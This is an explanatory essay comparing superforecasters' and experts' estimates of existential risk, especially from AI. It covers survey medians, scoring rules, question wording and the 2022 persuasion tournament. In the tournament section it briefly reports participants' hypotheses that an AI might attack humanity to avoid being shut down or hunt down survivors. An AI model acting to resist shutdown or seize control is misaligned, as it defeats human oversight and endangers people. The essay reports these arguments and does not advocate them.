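# Superforecasters, expert surveys and existential risk: what informed panels estimate, and whether to defer to them

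## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Existential risk is the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Discussions usually focus on nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). There is no series of past cases from which to compute a rate, so many of the published figures are judgements that researchers collect by asking informed people for a probability. They have asked two groups in particular, specialists and superforecasters. Specialists know a risk or its field, as a virologist knows pathogens. Superforecasters don't need special knowledge of the risk, but they have a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about world politics.

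One conjecture is that superforecasters who had properly studied the arguments for existential risk would settle on a lower probability than the median answer in surveys of experts, and that a modest person should then adopt their figure. A person is "modest" in this technical sense if she gives her own reasoning no special weight merely because it is hers.

The conjecture combines three claims. The convergence claim is that informed superforecasters would arrive at similar estimates. The lower-estimate claim is that those estimates would be below the experts' median. The deference claim is that modesty requires the rest of us to adopt the superforecasters' estimate.

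Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose the median expert in a survey says 5%. A panel whose members all come to think the risk is about 10% has converged, but on a higher estimate. A panel with a median of 0.5%, whose members' estimates range from one in a million to 30%, has a lower estimate but has not converged. A panel might also agree on 0.5% and still not merit deference, because its members earned their reputation on other kinds of question. And the deference claim, read as a conditional, could be correct even if no panel ever converges, or if a panel converges on a higher estimate than the experts', in which case deference would require a sceptic to become more worried.

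### Who the superforecasters are

The term "superforecaster" comes from research on political prediction. In a 2005 study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 subject-matter experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, concede that the study did not draw out the experts' best forecasts. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part.

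In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began sponsoring a forecasting tournament among five research teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won it. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2%, called superforecasters, into elite teams. In the second year there were five of these elite teams, each with 12 members.

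People could later become superforecasters by a second route. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts both those who finished in the top 2% in any year of the IARPA tournament and those who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator adds its best performers to the pool. Most superforecasters qualified through the tournament. By either route, the title means that someone beat nearly all the other volunteers on the same questions, not that they met a fixed standard of foresight.

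Some of the experts the project consulted expected superforecasters to slip back toward the average, as they would if their early success had been luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they instead held their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. But their record partly reflects the conditions they worked under, because they also received a flattering title and able teammates. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well they would have done without the title.

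The range of questions in the record matters more for the conjecture. The intelligence community chose the questions, more than 200 of them in the first two years, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives the time range as a few weeks to several months. A question about human extinction by 2100 lies far outside that range, and no forecaster has ever had feedback on that subject. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts, warns that there is limited evidence that the superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI, to long ranges, or to events unlike those of the past.

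### How forecasters earn a score

IARPA ranked the teams by the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with 1 standing for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Two versions of the score are in use. The original adds the squared gap for "it will not happen" to the squared gap for "it will", which doubles every figure above. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says the tournament used the original version. Brier scores from different publications are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

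A forecaster gets her best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on her report, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

The same formula barely penalises large relative errors on very unlikely events. If the right answer is 50% and a forecaster says 60%, her average penalty rises by 0.01. If the right answer is 0.3% and she says 3%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but her average penalty rises by only about 0.0007. She could routinely be wrong by that factor on very unlikely events and still finish near the top of a tournament in which most questions were closer calls. This is a serious weakness here, because disputes over existential risk are often about whether a small number should be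 ten times smaller. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which sets out plans for tournaments on the subject, proposes training participants in judgements below 1% and argues that scoring rules must give people a reason to make fine distinctions in that range.

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the things she gives a 70% chance occur. Tetlock and colleagues cite work that found Good Judgment Project forecasters about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, the usual model of good calibration. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster informative. Someone who knows that it rains on a fifth of days and says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. She also needs discrimination, the ability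 to give higher probabilities to the days when it rains.

Testing calibration takes many resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known, and rarer events require more of them. Suppose a forecaster says 1% on each of 100 unrelated questions and none of the events happen. The chance of that result is 37% if the true probability was 1% every time, and 90% if it was 0.1%. The result therefore does little to show which probability was right, and for human extinction there is not even one trial that a forecaster could learn from.

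### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Published estimates refer to different events, sometimes under the same name.

In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe was an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is more than 800 million people in a world of eight billion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history meets this definition, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

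In the same tournament, extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Some people could survive, but about 99.99994% of the present population would have to disappear. A war that killed 95% of humanity in a year would be a catastrophe but would fall well short of extinction, so a forecaster can consistently give a sizeable probability to catastrophe and a minute one to extinction.

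Existential catastrophe is the most loosely defined of the terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Extinction of the human species* adopts, covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases that such definitions should include even though people survive: a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

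Hadshar describes Ord's definition as strictly broader than the tournament's, which would make existential catastrophe a category that includes every extinction and some other cases. But Greaves points out that if other beings with the same morally important qualities replaced *Homo sapiens*, the change need not be a catastrophe at all. On that view, some events that would count as extinction in the tournament are not existential catastrophes, so the two categories overlap but neither contains the other.

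The terms also differ in whether a judge could settle a forecast that uses them. A judge could in principle count survivors to decide whether a catastrophe or an extinction had taken place, but could not decide whether a loss was permanent. Greaves observes that someone living just after a global totalitarian takeover could not be sure that it would last, and so could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had occurred, if the definition depends on what is actually lost.

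Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods or causes. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and the tournament's longest-range risk questions to 2100. A constant yearly risk that comes to 4% between 2022 and 2100 comes to 5% by 2120, so the later date alone raises the figure by a quarter. Some questions concern a single cause, such as AI, and others concern all causes together. One person could therefore answer 1% on one questionnaire and 10% on another without changing her mind. Two groups' answers show which group is more worried only if both answered the same question.

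### Why a median is not an agreement

A survey median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order from lowest to highest. Nobody in the group has to endorse it, and the highest and lowest answers have very little effect on it. The table shows three invented panels of five people, each estimating the same risk.

| Panel | The five answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% | 1% | 5.3% |
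| After discussion, if they agree | 0.8%, 0.9%, 1%, 1.1%, 1.2% | 1% | 1% |
| After discussion, if they split | 0.001%, 0.01%, 1%, 30%, 60% | 1% | 18.2% |

The median is 1% throughout. In one version, discussion brings the panel close to unanimity, and in the other it splits the panel into two camps, one of which puts the chance of disaster close to 50%. Four of the five members change their answers in each version, but a researcher who published only medians would report that the discussion had no effect.

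A median can also fall without anyone changing their mind. If the two most worried members of the panel in the top row drop out, the median of those who remain is 0.5%. This can happen in any study that takes months, since the people who stay to the end may not be typical of those who began.

A low median means only that at least half of a group gave a low answer; the other half could have said anything higher. Murphy and colleagues distinguish how unsure each forecaster is from how much the forecasters disagree with one another, a difference that a single summary figure hides. Ten people who each say 10% are all equally unsure. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the average is still 10%, but they disagree sharply and each has very little doubt.

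### What would confirm or refute each claim

The convergence claim gains support if people whose estimates start far apart finish close together after study. Closeness should be measured as a ratio, because 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but one is a hundred times the other. Agreement within one panel is weak support, since members may copy each other, and agreement between panels that never met would be much stronger. If estimates remain far apart after months of serious study by people with a reason to be accurate, that counts against the claim. Defenders of the claim should say beforehand how much study is enough, because otherwise they could dismiss any contrary result by replying that the panel had not studied enough.

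Testing the lower-estimate claim requires comparing the informed panel's estimates with the experts' for the same outcome, date and cause. The claim fails if the panel's median is at or above the experts'. If the panel's median is lower, the claim is correct, but studying the subject may not be the reason, because superforecasters might have been sceptical from the start. To find out whether studying lowered their estimates, researchers need estimates from before and after it, and preferably also from superforecasters who did not study the subject.

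No survey can establish the deference claim by itself, because the claim needs a philosophical premise as well as a factual one. The factual premise is that the panel is more likely to be right on this kind of question than the specialists or the reader. The philosophical premise, which philosophers dispute, is that modesty then requires the reader to adopt the panel's probability instead of counting it as one piece of evidence among several. The factual premise would be weaker if specialists proved more accurate on long-range or technical questions, or if neither group did better than chance on them. Karger and colleagues treated the right mix of generalists and specialists as an open question when they drew up their plans. They also recognized that it would be hard to settle, because the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve and the relevance of those that resolve quickly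 is debatable.

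## What surveys of experts and forecasters report

Many of the figures quoted as expert opinion on AI risk come from two series of surveys. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Experts and superforecasters answer the same questions only in LEAP, so it is the better source for comparing how worried the two groups are.

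### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes this survey as the largest of its kind. AI Impacts worded the question about extinction in several ways. In the most general version, it asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

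The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

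The general version sets no deadline and covers more than extinction. A researcher's answer should also include the chance that people survive indefinitely under the control of machines, although news reports often present it as the probability that everyone will die.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the method. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at any of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

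On the general version, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles that fit those shares: 1%, 10% and 25%. A quarter of respondents therefore gave estimates at least 25 times higher than those of the lowest quarter.

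The median doubled from 5% to 10% in 14 months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so opinion may have shifted less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few more respondents give the higher one. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was already close to half on some versions of the question, so a small increase would be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts also drew up a new list of invitees, so some of the difference may come from who replied.

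The low response rate is a more serious limit. About 760 people gave at least a 10% chance in the pooled data, which is less than 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. The people who didn't reply may have been less worried, more worried or too busy. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts took its list from. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. The survey's lead researcher thinks critics underrate its method, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she partly blames a terse write-up of the 2022 round. Even so, the 10% median describes the researchers who replied, and nobody knows how well they represent the field.

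### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its Wave 9 survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the same threshold used in the 2022 tournament.

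The institute asked for forecasts with no assumption about AI progress, and again under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
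| 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The scenario medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The medians without a scenario come from a Bloomberg report that Insider.gr carried in Greek. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same expert figures for 2030 and 2050.

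Superforecasters gave a lower median estimate than experts for every date, but the gap was only about a factor of two for 2050 and 2100. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey disagreed far more among themselves, with an upper-quartile estimate 25 times the lower-quartile one.

Estimates depended more on the pace of AI progress than on which group a forecaster belonged to. The experts' median for 2030 was about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and their medians for 2050 and 2100 were five times as high. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

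Insider.gr reports that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled both groups' estimates. That would put superforecasters at around 5% by 2100 and experts at 10%. If so, the two groups would still differ by a factor of two after assuming that very capable AI arrives by 2030, and most of their disagreement would be about what such systems would lead to rather than when people will build them.

Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent, and the median among experts was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts who attributed a high share to AI argued that it would be involved in nearly every route to catastrophe, while those who attributed a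 low share thought the other routes remained dangerous without it.

### Where superforecasters expect more from AI

The superforecasters gave lower estimates for catastrophe, but their other answers suggest that this is not because they doubt AI will do much harm or have much effect at all.

Wave 9 included a question about a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

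Any AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also pass this lower threshold. Dividing the median for the catastrophe by the median for the lower threshold therefore gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thinks it is that harm passing the threshold will grow that large. For 2050, this is about 1.3% for superforecasters (0.88% divided by 70%) and 3.2% for experts (2% divided by 62%). These ratios of medians need not match any one person's view, but the figures suggest that superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks at least as much as experts do, and are more confident that people will contain them.

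Superforecasters also expected highly capable AI slightly sooner. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

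According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters and experts both gave a median 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The three-year gap is small compared with the experts' middle range of 2039 to 2065, but if superforecasters were generally more sceptical about AI, their median year would be later than the experts', not earlier.

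The superforecasters were also more hopeful about AI's effects. About 70% of them expected its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Their lower estimate of the risk of catastrophe thus seems to go with a belief that society will cope with powerful AI. That belief is hard to test with the short-range political questions on which they earned their title.

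Other questions in Wave 9 were about governments and crime. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Unlike forecasts about 2100, some of these can be scored within a few years.

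### Comparing 2026 with 2022

The 2022 tournament and Wave 9 used the same death toll and dates, so their medians are comparable. Each ratio is the specialists' or experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| AI catastrophe by | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Ratio | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
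| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' median for 2100 fell from about 5.6 to about 2.1, mostly because the experts' median fell. If the experts' median had stayed at 12%, the rise in the superforecasters' median would have lowered the ratio only to 5.

The pattern is different for 2030. The experts' median barely moved, while the superforecasters' rose tenfold, from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, even though the time left until the deadline had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half. This suggests that superforecasters became more concerned about the near term, but the evidence is weak because the group's membership had changed and its medians are so small.

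These figures don't show whether experts have become less worried since 2022, because they come from different groups. The tournament's figures come from about 30 AI specialists who had spent months debating with superforecasters. LEAP's expert group consists of different people, chosen in a different way, and includes economists and policy researchers. AI Impacts' median went up between 2023 and 2024, but it comes from yet another population and is based on a different question.

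Other surveys suggest how much the choice of respondents can matter. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people prominent in work on existential risk and AI safety, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answering an adapted version of the AI Impacts question gave a median in the 40–60% band before the event. The paper lists self-selection as one likely reason this was higher than AI Impacts' 5%, along with changes to the wording and answer format and two years of progress in AI.

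Researchers have to ask the same people twice to find out whether they have changed their minds. LEAP has done this on another subject, AI's overall importance. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

In the two groups, 264 people forecast AI's level in 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved because the superforecasters raised their forecasts more. This is evidence that the groups are converging on the size of AI's effects, but the forecasts did not cover the chance of disaster. Most individuals hardly changed their forecasts, and 74% ended within one level of their first.

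### How wording and answer format move the numbers

People's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by asking members of the public about existential risk in two formats. When people answered in percentages, their median was 5%. When they answered in odds of the form "1 in X", their median was 1 in 15 million (about 0.000007%), which is 750,000 times smaller.

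The versions differed in both the answer format and the example probabilities they showed people, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from each. Both could plausibly matter. Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may type 1% or 5% into a percentage box because those feel like small numbers, and few people would think to type 0.0001%. The odds format makes one in a million as easy to write as one in a hundred, and an example of a rare event gives people something to compare with.

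Members of the public have less practice with probabilities than specialists do, and a shift that large may be peculiar to them. But a much weaker version of the same effect could account for some of the gap between experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters have practised making fine distinctions between probabilities, while an AI researcher may rarely have had reason to choose between 0.5% and 2%. The LEAP medians partly fit this explanation. The two groups were close on the smaller harm event, where both medians were well above 50%, but differed by a factor of two or three on catastrophe, where both were tiny. A real disagreement about catastrophe would produce the same pattern, so the medians alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

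Examples can also be other people's forecasts. The 2022 tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. Unsure participants may have stayed near that figure, in which case their answers were not fully independent of the earlier surveys.

Kauk may have found an extreme case of this in AI systems. He put the general AI Impacts question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers'. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers likely echo published text. Such agreement adds little evidence, as would agreement among human panelists who had all started from the same published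 median.

Wording affects answers even when the probabilities are not small. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of this by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap is surprising because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts could not fully explain it. If phrasing can move researchers' answers by half a century on a subject they know well, their answers about human extinction deserve at least as much caution.

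Readers and writers of a survey question can also misunderstand it. An early LEAP question about scenarios of AI progress asked forecasters to predict which scenario panellists would later judge to have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, then corrected its report after critics objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records. The 80% figure for AGI is likewise the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

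The word "catastrophe" causes similar trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. The panel put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, assuming society carries on as usual.

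An expert could give both that estimate and the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave for the same year without contradicting herself, because the two studies set different thresholds. The MIT study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that severe damage to democracy or privacy could also qualify. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths, and financial losses don't count toward it.

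### What one-off surveys cannot show

Careful wording can make a survey a more accurate record of what people believe when they answer, but it cannot show that those beliefs are well founded. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that its authors republished in October 2026, argues that forecasts of existential risk from AI, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast, do not come from a validated model or method. One of its authors advises LEAP and thinks the panel extremely valuable, so the objection is not to forecasting in general. If the essay is right, the 2.4% and 5% figures may be just two sets of guesses. The surveys would still help show who disagrees and about what, but a reader would have little reason to adopt either figure.

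A single round of answers also doesn't show how far discussion would bring experts together. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all of LEAP's questions, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. More discussion might reduce the disagreement, but it would do less to reduce the uncertainty each expert already reports.

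The conjecture is about superforecasters who have properly studied the arguments, and a one-off survey cannot identify them. Some of LEAP's superforecasters may have read about AI risk for years, while others may have thought about it for a few minutes before answering. Their median of 2.4% combines both groups and is weak evidence of what either would conclude after serious study. The same problem applies to the experts, many of whom know how to build AI systems but may never have examined the argument that such systems could kill a tenth of humanity.

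## The 2022 tournament in which forecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists spent June to October explaining their estimates to each other. Unlike people who fill in a questionnaire, they had to defend their numbers to others who disagreed. Some of the prize money went to people whose arguments others found useful. If debate among informed people produces agreement about existential risk, the tournament should have produced some.

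Published accounts disagree about how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the same post has a table of AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. The institute's page gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which must be correct.

### How the tournament worked

Ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is so slow, as Karger and colleagues argued a few months before the XPT began. The XPT's organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accurate forecasts, and they collected estimates several times so that they could see whether the arguments had any effect. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, described four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

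1. Each participant made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

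Participants also wrote down their reasons at each stage, more than five million words in all.

The forecasts from the first stage provide the baseline that a test of the conjecture needs.

Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) counts 59 questions in total and reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. That is a lot of time for a survey, but someone who spent 50 hours and answered all 59 questions would have had only about 50 minutes for each, including the time to read and answer other people's arguments.

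The institute set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the short-range questions. Accuracy bonuses were impractical for questions reaching to 2100, so participants earned rewards on the long-range questions by predicting what other participants would forecast. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

Participants also gave their own estimates of the long-range risks, and most of the published medians come from those answers. Accuracy on these questions earned no reward, so no money depended directly on whether someone put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% or 3%, although Hadshar counts the incentives as a difference from ordinary expert surveys. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the XPT on Astral Codex Ten, doubts that this distorted the results. He points out that participants had little to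 gain from misstating such small numbers, since survival until 2100 would hardly show who had been right. Survival would be only 1.03 times as likely under an estimate of 0.4% as under one of 3% (0.996 divided by 0.97).

### What the two groups forecast

The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. For individual risks, "specialists" means the experts who work on that risk, and for the totals it means all the experts in the tournament.

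| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | – | – |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Biological catastrophe | 1.8% | – | – |
| Biological extinction | 0.012% | – | – |
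| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

Most of these figures come from Hadshar, who lists the nuclear catastrophe and biological medians for superforecasters only. The specialists' totals are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The specialists' nuclear extinction figure comes from a reader's comment below that announcement, and Karger rounds it to 0.5%.

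Participants did not debate the biological estimates. The institute's funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information, so the institute asked about it in a single survey after the tournament. Each biological figure is also the sum of separate medians for natural and engineered pathogens, because the institute did not ask about the combined risk.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors. The medians imply that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a roughly 18% chance of ending in extinction (0.38% divided by 2.13%), and specialists 25%. Judging only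 by the medians, the two groups' disagreement about AI extinction was mostly over whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

The institute stressed in its announcement that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. As a ratio, though, the gap on nuclear extinction was almost as large as the gap on AI extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the better measure depends on the use. Someone who multiplies a probability by the harm at stake should look at the ratio, since an estimate ten times higher makes the expected harm ten times larger, but percentage points are better for judging whether a risk exceeds 5%.

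The disagreement about AI was proportionally much larger over short periods. For extinction by 2030, the specialists' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. For extinction by 2050, the ratio was 37.

Opinion also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Hadshar reports that the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had a tournament median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Leaving out ten people can shift the middle of a ranked list of 88 by at most five places, so even superforecasters near the middle gave noticeably different answers. The AI specialists' median fell from 3% to 2% when Hadshar counted only the 21 who answered the survey. The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts had a median of 0.088%, so at least eight superforecasters gave 0.088% or less,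 while at least half of all 88 gave 0.38% or more.

The published confidence intervals measure how precisely the study estimated the median, as one reader of the announcement explained to another who had noticed that they seemed narrow. An interval can be narrow even if many people's answers are far from the median. For the superforecasters' median on total extinction, the upper limit was only about twice the lower.

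Participants agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. The institute asked them to divide three things among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion that would be the world's entire spending on them. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was currently short of money but nuclear risk deserved more overall.

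### What they argued about

Karger's team summarised the debates from participants' written reasons, so its account depends partly on what the staff thought important. On AI, the sceptics did not think it was obvious how a computer system could kill everyone. Hadshar reports that they argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that people would defend themselves. They also expected that governments would regulate dangerous systems and that operators would keep them away from critical infrastructure.

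The worried participants listed methods an AI could use, such as engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that it might need to succeed only once. It might attack to prevent people from shutting it down, or use up resources they need to live. These participants also expected people to hand over control willingly, because automated systems would be much more efficient.

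The two sides also disagreed about timing, though less than one might expect. The specialists' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about economic growth. Specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this difference helps explain the disagreement about risk. Superforecasters expected AI to become very capable but expected society to absorb it slowly and under regulation.

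The follow-up survey gives some idea of how much the timing mattered. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
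| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

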